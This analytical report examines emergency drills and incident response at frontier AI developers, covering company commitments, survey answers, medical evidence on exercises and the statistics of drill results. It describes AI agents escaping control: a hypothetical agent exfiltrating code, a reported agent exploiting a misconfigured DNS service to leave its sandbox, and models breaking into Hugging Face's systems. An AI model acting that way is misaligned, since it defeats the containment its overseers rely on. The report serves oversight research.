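In an invented example of a drill, a developer wants to know whether it can withdraw a faulty update within an hour. Late on a Saturday, testers send simulated traffic to a copy of the developer's chatbot that no customer can reach. The copy produces 600 harmful responses a minute until staff restore the previous version.

| Stage | Minutes | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
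| Detection: from the first harmful response until an analyst confirms the problem | 25 | 15,000 |
| Escalation: until someone with authority approves a rollback | 40 | 24,000 |
| Rollback: until the previous version is running everywhere | 55 | 33,000 |
| Total | 120 | 72,000 |

In a real emergency, 72,000 harmful responses would have gone out. The team missed its target by an hour, and the observers noted why. The analyst phoned a manager who had moved to another department, then a deputy who did not know that deputies could approve a rollback. Engineers had given the old model's servers to another project and had to free them.

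Halving the escalation time would save 20 minutes and prevent 12,000 harmful responses. Halving the rollback time would prevent 16,500, but might require paying for idle servers. Correcting a phone list and briefing the deputies, which would speed up escalation, costs almost nothing.

A better fix may be to let engineers prepare the old version while they wait for approval, so that the 40-minute wait falls within the 55 minutes of technical work. The whole process would then take 80 minutes, still 20 over the company's target, and the model would give 48,000 harmful responses, 24,000 fewer than before. This assumes that the final switch takes almost no time and is the only step that needs approval. Once the two stages overlap, faster escalation saves no more time unless rollback also speeds up.

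A tabletop exercise would probably have missed much of this. Suppose the same team had talked through the scenario two months earlier and estimated 10 minutes for escalation and 15 for rollback. With the right manager in the room, nobody would have had to find a phone number, and everyone would have agreed that the old model was available because the plan listed it. A good facilitator might have exposed the confusion about deputies for much less money by asking who decides when the manager is out of reach, but could hardly have discovered the missing servers unless someone at the table already knew about them.

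The after-action report would assign the contact list, the deputies' briefing and the servers to three named people, each with a deadline. A repeat drill a few months later, on a different night and with other staff on call, would show whether the changes worked for people who hadn't taken part in the first one.

### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

Planners who rely on their imagination tend to rehearse emergencies they already expect. The AI-specific events that Gekker and colleagues want companies to rehearse are a start, but a list like this can have gaps. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards.

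Mylius proposes one from safety engineering, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts already use in aviation and rail. It has four stages:

1. List the losses that the company wants to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they get back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe if someone omits it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
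4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Mylius demonstrates the method on a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside a company and might smuggle out confidential code. One control action is shutting the agent down. Staff might fail to do so, shut it down when nothing has happened, act too late or leave it off for too long. Mylius then asks why they might act too late. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to take the code but let the agent keep working under closer watch, because research leaders want to finish an important project and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them.

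A drill could reveal this problem, but a test of the shutdown switch would not, because the switch works. While the on-call team is deciding what to do, a senior researcher who knows it is a drill would phone and ask for two more hours. Observers would then see whether the team can refuse. Mylius suggests that companies share such scenarios with governments, which could use them in response plans and tabletop exercises.

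The evidence that STPA finds problems other methods miss is promising but indirect. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and it is easier to judge what would have prevented an incident after it has happened. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find these scenarios, and did not test them in drills.

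The analysis can also produce far more scenarios than a company could rehearse. The demonstration starts from 18 hazards, and most control actions can go wrong in several ways. Planners would have to choose, perhaps by prioritizing scenarios where a person must act quickly to prevent a severe loss. They could use ordinary software tests to check for many of the purely technical faults, such as a command that fails to clear an agent's memory.

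### Why drills need a schedule

A successful drill is evidence about the people, procedures and models it tested, and these change. Grance and colleagues recommend holding exercises regularly and after reorganisations or changes to the plan. They note that US federal agencies must exercise or test their incident response capabilities at least once a year. High staff turnover may call for more frequent tests, since a company can lose its practised responders even if its plan stays the same.

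People who stay also lose skills they rarely use. An engineer may approve code every day but withdraw a model only once in several years. HSEEP lists practising and maintaining skills among the purposes of a drill, though it gives no figures for how fast skills decline. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop simulations for AI companies, computing providers and government agencies, so that staff remember emergency procedures and the lessons of earlier close calls.

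Another reason for AI developers to repeat drills is that the system they would have to control keeps changing. A new model may need different servers, use tools that its predecessor lacked or behave in ways that existing monitors do not recognise. The version that staff restored in the last drill may no longer exist. If a developer replaces its main model every few months but holds one drill a year, it will replace most of its models without ever rehearsing with them. It could repeat short, single-function drills, such as a timed rollback, with every major release, and keep the annual date for a larger exercise that includes executives and outside partners.

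## What AI developers have promised and reported about drills

OpenAI once planned to hold regular drills under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its original policy on catastrophic risks from its models. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel with members from across the company, would call for drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and the Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks, would manage them.

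OpenAI wanted staff to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to work out default responses to the scenarios it could foresee. It also wanted to test how those responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture", which is more ambitious than timing a rollback. Such a drill might present executives with a serious fault just before a product launch and observe whether they accept a delay.

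OpenAI's framework only recommended holding drills at least yearly, and company leaders had the final say on drills unless the board overruled them. OpenAI made a firmer commitment on the web page summarising the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes that page as saying the Preparedness team "will conduct regular safety drills".

OpenAI said it would share reports and decisions with its board and, with some redactions, its staff, but it did not promise to publish the results of its drills. It committed to outside audits of its model evaluations and the related safeguards, but not of the drills. OpenAI could therefore have fully kept its promise on drills without anyone outside the company knowing.

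The framework ends with two slow-moving example scenarios, and neither requires anyone to stop a model that is already doing harm. In one, OpenAI forecasts that a model still in training will reach a critical level of hacking ability within six months, and the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board all take part in the decision.

### From drills to red-teaming

OpenAI's promise to run drills lasted 16 months. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions drills only in the change log, where OpenAI explains that it is giving them lower priority in favour of "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming" and assessing its safeguards.

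The change is defensible because OpenAI was releasing models more often, and continuous testing can keep pace with releases better than a yearly drill. Some of the tests OpenAI suggests in the new version also measure how people respond. Staff could time how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), or study whether people act on a monitor's alerts before significant harm occurs. But OpenAI offers these as examples and does not commit to any of them.

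Red-teaming is a poor substitute for a drill, because it can show that a filter fails but not whether the manager on call knows how to withdraw the model. The 2025 version also has no replacement for the test of commercial pressure, whose effect on a response may be the hardest part to examine without a drill.

OpenAI may have continued to hold drills after giving them lower priority. It appears to have published no date, scenario or after-action report for a safety drill under either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held even one while the promise was in force.

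*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to run the drills, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. The framework had stopped assigning the team any drills more than a year earlier.

OpenAI has not restored the promise in its later documents. Its May 2026 governance framework does not mention drills. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it did not mention drills there either. On 1 September it was still using the Preparedness Framework to classify its Astra model, according to *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

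### A rule, a switch and a real emergency

OpenAI has become more specific about how its staff should respond to incidents, though it has not reported rehearsing that response. Under a rule it described in August 2026, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear, and it would be a good objective for a drill.

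A real emergency came a month later, on 20 September. An AI agent working on a training task that involved searching for information exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to a chatbot outside its restricted environment. OpenAI's timings appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that.

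If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response overran it by about two hours. Part of the delay may have been technical, as the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) suggests. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

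In November, OpenAI described a faster switch. Its *Control Room* explains how a central system tracks research models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the switch to stop the models even if Control Room itself goes down.

The 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to act. Control Room should remove most of the September delay if it came from a broken switch, but a faster switch would have made little difference if staff spent most of that time working out what had happened or who could approve a stop. Timing the decision and the shutdown separately in a drill would show which problem remains.

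OpenAI continuously tests its technical safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, it has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers around its research systems. OpenAI has not publicly described a similar test of the people who receive the alerts.

### Other developers' commitments

In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to write procedures for several kinds of incident and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. Its examples were a pause in training after a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a released model. These were more concrete than anything in OpenAI's promise, but Anthropic did not say how often it would hold the exercises or whether it would publish the results.

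It is unclear whether the policy still includes this commitment. Version 3 was a major rewrite in 2026, and the contents page of version 3.1 has no heading for incident response.

The rewrite also affected one emergency that Anthropic had planned to rehearse, having to stop a training run. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July assessment of nine AI companies, criticises Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0. Staff can still practise stopping a run, but the exercise is less useful if the policy no longer makes clear when they must stop one. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of any exercise.

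In their better-known safety frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have made no comparable promise to rehearse their incident response. Meta's 2025 framework does include exercises, but they are threat-modelling workshops. xAI wrote in August 2025 that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, it might alert law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved or temporarily shut the system down, but it did not say that staff would practise these steps.

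A company can hold drills without promising them, and its security department may routinely rehearse for break-ins. Public frameworks are therefore a poor guide to what companies do, and the most direct alternative is to ask the companies.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute sends companies a questionnaire for each edition of its index. One question asks which parts of an emergency response capability they have in place, and offers five main options:

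- a way to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year;
- a way to restrict a model's capabilities quickly, such as its web browsing, also tested in the past year;
- at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past year;
- a written plan with thresholds, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week;
- round-the-clock contacts with the relevant government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

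Companies can also choose "none of the above" or write their own answer. All the answers below are the companies' own statements.

The Future of Life Institute recorded in its Winter 2025 edition that Z.ai claimed every capability on the list, including the live drill. Z.ai gave the same answer in the Summer 2026 edition. The one-year periods covered by the two answers overlap, so a single drill in the second half of 2025 could support both.

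Z.ai's published answers give no date, scenario or result, and the survey question does not define "full live". Z.ai might have withdrawn a model from its public service with officials and cloud providers taking part, or its engineers might have spent an afternoon practising on a copy. Both could reasonably count as a "drill/simulation", but they would show very different levels of readiness.

The rest of Z.ai's record is little help in judging the claim. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but notes that Z.ai has published no safety framework. The institute's expert panel gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment and a D- overall.

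OpenAI answered in prose both times and did not mention a drill. Its one example was the GPT-4o rollback, which was more than a year old when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and so no longer fell within the period the question covers.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to answer in prose rather than select from the options. Some options combine several claims, and a company that has tested a rollback only on its public models could not honestly select the first one, which also covers internal deployments. The drill option is simpler, and OpenAI could have selected it if it had held a full live drill that year. OpenAI did not, which suggests that it held no such drill, though a company whose lawyers prefer general descriptions might have given the same answer even if it had held one.

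Anthropic only referred the institute to its scaling policy, compliance framework and transparency pages. Google DeepMind and Meta returned the Summer 2026 survey but left this question blank. Meta answered the previous question, about whether it had a plan to keep advanced AI controllable, by linking to its safety framework. Companies could have selected "none of the above", so a blank answer is not an admission that a company has nothing in place.

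Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, so one company out of nine, Z.ai, claims to have held a live drill. The true number may be higher, because a company has little to lose by not reporting a drill. It could also be zero if Z.ai's exercise did not amount to a live drill.

### Exercises about the "day after"

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported a different kind of exercise. According to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to be a large cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water.

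OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises", in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It added that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

OpenAI's statement describes tabletop exercises and is the clearest public confirmation that the company still rehearses emergencies of some kind. But it does not include how often the exercises take place, who attends or whether any involve stopping a model. Curi reports that the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that politicians would pass after a disaster.

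Rehearsing the political aftermath of an attack is very different from rehearsing containment. Suppose someone uses an AI model to shut down a payments network. In a containment exercise, analysts must find the attacker's accounts, persuade someone to approve a restriction and warn the banks before more systems fail. Minutes matter, and they succeed if they limit the damage. An exercise about the aftermath starts after payments have stopped. Executives and lobbyists have days or weeks to decide how to explain the attack, which bills to support and how to respond to calls for a ban. They may count it a success if the company is still allowed to operate.

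A company could do the second task well and the first badly, for example by having a senator's phone number ready while the contact list for its own engineers is out of date. The tasks overlap in places, since both depend on knowing who speaks for the company and which officials to call. Legislators who understand the technology might also write better laws in a crisis. But none of this helps to stop a model, and the companies have an obvious interest in what those legislators learn.

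Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders, so the balance of the exercises could differ between companies. A political reporter is also less likely to hear about containment drills. Still, many of the insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, the companies have little time left to test whether their containment plans work.

### Joint exercises with governments

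Joint exercises let a company test how well it works with the agencies it would have to call in an incident, which it cannot do by rehearsing alone. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents with private companies. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia talking through a simulated cybersecurity incident that involved an AI system. CISA held another exercise later that year and used the lessons in a playbook on sharing AI security information, which it published in January 2025.

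These exercises produced a playbook that outsiders can read, while the companies' own drills have produced nothing that outsiders can read. The playbook gives general guidance and does not report how any participant performed. The exercises concentrated on cooperation between organisations during a cyberattack, and did not require a developer to decide whether its own model had got out of control, or to stop it.

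The agencies have since issued more guidance, including practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. There seems to be no public account of a later joint exercise in which a frontier developer had to contain one of its own models. Such an exercise could take place in secret for good security reasons, and the officials who took part would at least see the company respond.

### The record by company

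In this table, "published evidence" means a date, scenario, timing or after-action report that would let an outsider judge a drill. The survey answers come from the Summer 2026 edition.

| Company | Public promise | Reported practice | Published evidence from drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Drills at a recommended minimum of once a year (2023); lower priority since April 2025 | Discussion-based "preparedness exercises", confirmed to Axios; no drill mentioned in its survey answer | None found; it has published timings from a real incident in September 2026 |
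| Anthropic | Exercises for incident scenarios (2024); unclear whether the promise survives in version 3 | Survey answer refers to its policies; declined to comment to Axios | None found |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Left the survey question blank | None found |
| Meta | None found; its 2025 framework covers threat-modelling workshops | Left the survey question blank | None found |
| xAI | None found; its 2025 framework lists possible emergency measures | Did not return the survey | None found |
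| Z.ai | No published safety framework | Claims a full live drill and a tested rollback within the past year | None found |

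## What research shows about the value of emergency exercises

Much of the published research on whether drills work comes from medicine, where hospitals and ambulance services have rehearsed emergencies for decades. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health professionals, about three-quarters of them from the United States. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about their emergency plans and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often reported that exercises helped them find gaps in their plans and gave them a chance to share lessons. Only a few of the studies followed participants long enough to see whether they worked differently afterwards or coped better in a real emergency.

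Some of these outcomes are much stronger evidence than others. The table ranks six of them from weakest to strongest, with examples from an AI developer.

| Outcome | Example at an AI developer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Staff say they could withdraw a faulty model quickly | People can feel ready and be wrong |
| Knowledge | Staff can name everyone who may approve a rollback | They may still fail to reach any of those people at 3 a.m. |
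| Faults found | Observers notice that the contact list is out of date | The list may stay out of date |
| Faults fixed | Someone corrects the list and tests it | Faults that nobody has noticed remain |
| Performance in a later drill | The next team completes the rollback faster | Staff may have learned the drill better than the job |
| Performance in a real emergency | Staff stop real harm sooner | Emergencies are rare and differ in severity, so comparisons are difficult |

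Most studies of emergency exercises measure their immediate effects on participants. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises on disasters with many casualties. Ten studies measured how participants reacted to the exercise, ten measured what they learned, and eight scored their performance during it. Only two looked at what participants later did in their jobs, and three looked at changes in their organisations.

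Even the two studies of later behaviour are weaker than that label suggests. One recorded that doctors who took a Swedish course later took roles such as preparedness coordinator, which shows commitment but is little evidence of how they would handle a disaster. The other, on the response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, relied on responders' own accounts.

### Confidence and knowledge

Participants' confidence after an exercise is easy to measure and usually high. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a tabletop exercise for national planners. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed afterwards that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but their own assessment can't establish whether their preparedness improved.

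Knowledge tests are an improvement because their questions have right answers, but a team of well-informed people may still respond slowly. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 19 teams of six clinicians treated a simulated patient with eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes seizures. A team's speed in giving the right drug was not measurably related to its members' scores on tests of knowledge, manual skill or attitudes to safety. The faster teams declared the emergency aloud sooner, and their members more often confirmed instructions as they carried them out. With only 19 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of knowledge, but it is a good reason to watch how a team works together as well as testing its members.

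Staff may also learn a procedure and then lack the means to carry it out. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes*, a paper on a South African trial, cites an earlier study comparing four sites where staff practised obstetric emergencies with four where they did not. The training improved knowledge and skills, but staff became no better at recognising or managing real complications. The researchers blamed staff turnover and an unreliable supply of drugs.

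It is also unclear how long the gains last. Among the 13 tabletop studies, Prashanth and colleagues mention only one that tested participants' knowledge again later, and it did so after a week.

### Trials in maternity wards

Some of the best evidence on how training affects real emergencies comes from obstetrics. Dangerous births are rare for any one team but common across a country, so researchers can randomly assign hospitals to training and then compare patient outcomes.

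Cochrane's *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome* combines eight randomised trials with more than 1,000 trainees and more than 200,000 pregnancies. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded that the training probably improves how teams perform at work. That finding rests on three trials with 2,398 staff. For patients, the results were mixed:

- Three trials with 28,731 participants found little or no difference in combined measures of harm to mothers or babies, though the certainty of this evidence was low.
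- Deaths among newborns were 30% lower with training in two trials, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 52% reduction to a 1% increase.
- In one trial, training halved injuries after shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. The interval ran from a 75% reduction to a 1% reduction.

The clearest benefit to babies therefore came in a sudden emergency with a known set of manoeuvres that staff can practise. One trial with such a wide interval can't establish that drills work best in these cases, but it would make sense if they did, because practice should help most when people already know the right response and only have to carry it out quickly.

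Studies without a control group report much larger gains. Papageorgiou and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of PROMPT, a training programme that began at a hospital in Bristol, and 37 reported improvements. In one, the time from diagnosing a trapped umbilical cord to delivering the baby fell from 25 minutes to 14. But that study compared 34 births before the training with 28 afterwards, over 15 years in which much else at the hospital could have changed.

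The reviewers, who work at or with a German hospital that uses PROMPT, read some of the evidence generously. They write that adverse outcomes at the hospital fell substantially after it adopted the training. Nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 cases of shoulder dystocia to 1 in 23, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

They list THISTLE, a trial of PROMPT in 12 Scottish maternity units, under "worsened outcomes", which is too harsh. Among 87,204 births, the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. However, the units introduced the training one after another, so the births after training tended to happen later, and some other change over time could explain the rise. The trial's adjusted results show no effect.

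Results are no clearer for emergencies outside childbirth. Cochrane's *The effects of interactive training of healthcare providers* covers life-threatening hospital emergencies more generally and leaves open whether such training improves care, because the studies conflict and have weak methods. The review covered 11 trials with about 2,000 staff and more than 300,000 patients, according to Papageorgiou and colleagues. The training may have made little or no difference to survival. The reviewers could not identify a feature, such as where the training took place or how many of the staff attended, that consistently made it work.

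### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

Large disasters are too rare for trials of this kind. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data on which programmes worked. Researchers therefore have to learn what they can from single events, and the timing in Manchester was unusually helpful.

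In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. In Exercise Socrates, which ran in real time, staff sent 187 simulated casualties of an attack on Manchester airport to hospitals under a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and more than 100 others needed hospital treatment.

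In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The researchers compared the two groups on 18 ratings and found a clear difference only in how workers rated their own training, which averaged 3.61 among those who had attended an exercise and 3.06 among the others. The two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance (4.06 against 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 against 4.30).

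The paper's abstract calls this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That is too strong for volunteers' opinions of themselves, especially when the two groups rated their performance almost equally. But the survey doesn't show the exercises were useless either. Interviewees described colleagues who had missed the exercises and were glad to work beside people who had attended. If trained staff helped untrained staff, comparing the two groups would understate the benefit.

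The interviews contain better evidence than the ratings. The new hospital plan was still a draft on the night of the bombing, and one interviewee said that the health services would not have used it without the confidence they gained from Socrates. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), an official investigation with no stake in the exercises, later accepted that the draft hospital plan, apparently the same one, had worked well. Casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff were waiting for them. This is one case, and the inquiry was still concerned about how long casualties took to reach hospital, but it links a drill to a decision in a real emergency that led to a good result, which outsiders confirmed.

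Socrates seems to have helped more than Elsa. Of the survey's 28 Socrates participants, 86% said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% of the 13 who attended Elsa. But both groups were small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose work on the night was different.

Socrates was more realistic than a discussion, but it used a simulation method called the Emergo Train System, which is cheaper than a full-scale exercise with actors and ambulances. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that such simulations offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, partly because they create similar time pressure. An AI developer might likewise get much of the value of a live drill from a timed exercise on a copy of its service.

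### Faults that nobody fixed

The police in Manchester had also held exercises, with a much worse result. Their plan gave a central role to the Force Duty Officer, the inspector who takes charge when a major incident begins. In May 2016, during Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock attack on a shopping centre, the officer could not keep up. Inspectors warned an assistant chief constable of the same risk that year. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the chairman of the inquiry into the bombing called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". On the night of the bombing, the Force Duty Officer again had too much to do.

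The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that a fire service manager who watched the Winchester Accord exercise was surprised at how long it took to send in firefighters and paramedics. The manager emailed the police to suggest a one-day course for commanders, in the hope of "stopping repetition of the same learning outcomes from multiple exercises". In March 2017 a tabletop exercise again raised concerns about communication. When the arena was bombed two months later, firefighters did not help the people in the room where the bomb went off, and only three paramedics entered it. The inquiry concluded that one of the 22 people who died would probably have survived with a better emergency response.

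Greater Manchester Police accepted that it had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the Force Duty Officer's workload. The inquiry blamed weak debriefs for some of the emergency services' failures to change, but found that the services had not always corrected the faults they did identify.

The hospitals, by contrast, changed some of their practices in the few weeks between Socrates and the bombing. One interviewee described the problems they fixed as basic and easy to solve, such as obstacles to getting blood to patients. Relieving an overloaded police inspector would have meant reorganising the control room and giving some of the inspector's powers to other people. Skryabina and colleagues cite research that distinguishes "single-loop" learning, in which an organisation corrects a particular process, from "double-loop" learning, in which it also questions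 the policies and assumptions behind that process. Organisations often miss the chance for double-loop learning.

AI developers can expect the same pattern. A wrong phone number is easy to correct, and nobody loses by it. But if a drill shows that the security team can't overrule the head of research, the fix takes power away from the head of research, who may help decide whether to make it. A developer that reports how many findings it has closed could have closed only the easy ones. Reporting which findings came up again in the next drill would be more informative.

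### False confidence, symbolic plans and the wrong scenario

The best-supported objection to drills is the failure to fix the faults they expose. Critics also argue that scripted drills breed false confidence. Participants know when the drill will start and roughly what will happen, so they do well and conclude that they are ready. Research partly supports this worry, since exercises reliably raise confidence but much less reliably improve results. Still, the confidence can be justified, as it was when Manchester's health services trusted their draft plan because they had tried it.

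A developer can check whether its staff are overconfident by asking them before a drill to predict how long each step will take, then comparing their predictions with the observers' timings.

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that an organisation writes for disasters it has little idea how to control, mainly to persuade others that it is in control. Some AI plans could fit this description. For example, a company can write that it will contain a model that has copied itself to outside computers, though nobody knows a dependable way to do so.

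A drill can show that a plan is unworkable, provided that the organisers let it fail. If the scenario stops just before a step that nobody knows how to perform, the drill can make an unworkable plan look sound. It therefore matters who sets the scenario and judges the result. In the American nuclear industry, government regulators grade the exercises. A simpler test of whether a plan is more than symbolic is to ask the people who would have to use it what it says. In the Manchester case, each of the city's emergency services had a plan for a terrorist attack, but the inquiry found that many of those who responded knew little or nothing about it.

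Organisations may also rehearse the wrong emergency. British officials prepared for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. No list of scenarios will be complete, which is a particular problem for AI because some of the most serious possible failures have never happened.

The choice of scenario may matter less than it seems. According to The Independent, the police took part in an exercise in July 2016 that simulated an attack in the same room that the bomber struck ten months later. The inquiry heard that problems seen in the exercises still recurred on the night of the attack. Exercise Socrates was set in a different place and included gunmen, who were absent from the real attack, but it was still useful because hospitals need a way to distribute casualties among themselves after any large attack.

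Planners can therefore get more from a drill by choosing steps that many emergencies share. Practicing how to reach the person who can stop a model will help whether the model is flattering users or attacking a bank. Practicing how to restore an earlier version will help with the flattery, and with the attack if the earlier version is safer, but not with stolen weights.

### How little a few passes prove

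A developer whose plan has succeeded in all three rehearsals does not have enough evidence to tell its board that the plan works, because a very unreliable plan could also succeed three times.

Let p be the share of emergencies in which the plan would fail. If the drills are independent of one another and representative of real emergencies, the chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

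| Drills passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 3 | 63% | 9 months |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 29 | 10% | Just over 7 years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 15 years |

A plan that fails 63% of the time would still pass three drills in a row about once in 20 attempts, so three passes alone can't rule out a failure rate that high. This doesn't mean the true rate is likely to be that high, and a developer may have other reasons to trust its plan, such as separate tests of each component.

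Real drills usually provide even less evidence than the table suggests. The results aren't independent if the same engineers take part each time, or representative if everyone knows the date. The plan also has to stay the same between drills. A developer that replaces its model every three months and holds one drill per model never gets past the table's first row for any of them, although what it learns about its staff and their contact lists will carry over.

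Recording how long a drill took is more informative than recording only whether it passed. If the target is an hour, three rollbacks that took 20, 22 and 25 minutes are more reassuring than three that took 55, 58 and 59, though both sets count as three passes.

Drills are far better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. One call to a disconnected number is enough to show that the contact list needs correcting, but drills can easily miss faults that appear less often. If a fault disrupts half of all responses, three independent drills have an 88% chance of revealing it. If it disrupts one response in five, the chance is 49% with three drills and 93% with twelve. If it disrupts one in fifty, twelve drills have a 22% chance of revealing it.

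A short programme of drills should catch the common faults and miss most of the rare ones. Developers can look for rare faults with less effort by using hazard analysis or by running automated tests of individual components thousands of times. If a developer reports a string of successes and no findings, either its plan is excellent or its drills are too easy, and early on the drills are more likely to be too easy.

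### What carries over to AI developers

The studies above can't show how much drills help an AI company. Frontier developers appear to have published no drill results, so outside researchers can't analyse them as Cochrane analysed the maternity trials. Uuk and colleagues surveyed experts' opinions of drills but did not measure the drills' effects. Cybersecurity exercises are closer to a developer's work than maternity drills are, but the medical reviews do not cover them, and Prashanth and colleagues deliberately excluded them.

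The finding most likely to carry over to AI developers is that exercises expose gaps in plans. Any large organisation can have unclear authority, missing equipment and people who don't know what a neighbouring team does. The eclampsia study probably carries over too, since saying early and plainly that an event is an emergency should save time in a data centre as well as in a hospital. AI companies may fail to fix the problems that exercises reveal at least as often as organisations in other fields, because they are under commercial pressure to keep models running.

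The size of the benefits in maternity wards probably does not carry over to AI developers. Midwives practise manoeuvres already known to be effective. Developers can do the same when they rehearse a rollback or blocking an account, but they may not know the right response to a model that evades its monitors, and a drill could train staff to carry out the wrong one quickly. Unlike a baby's shoulder stuck during birth, a thief or a misbehaving model may also react to what responders do. A game in which a team plays the adversary would rehearse such cases better than a fixed script.

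AI developers also have an advantage over hospitals because their systems can log the time of every alert, message and command. They do not have to rely on what responders remember months later.

AI developers could also run their own trial. Catastrophes are rare, but staff often handle minor alerts that require them to investigate and make a decision. A company with many on-call teams could randomly choose half of them for monthly drills, then compare how quickly and accurately the two groups handled real alerts over the following year. It would have to keep staff from moving between the groups, and good handling of minor alerts might not predict performance in a disaster. But the trial would measure real work, unlike most of the 86 studies in Skryabina and colleagues' first review. Several companies could also pool their results without revealing their procedures.

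## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of incident response

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has published more about its staff's response than any frontier developer appears to have published about a drill, so the incident is the best public evidence of how such a response works in practice.

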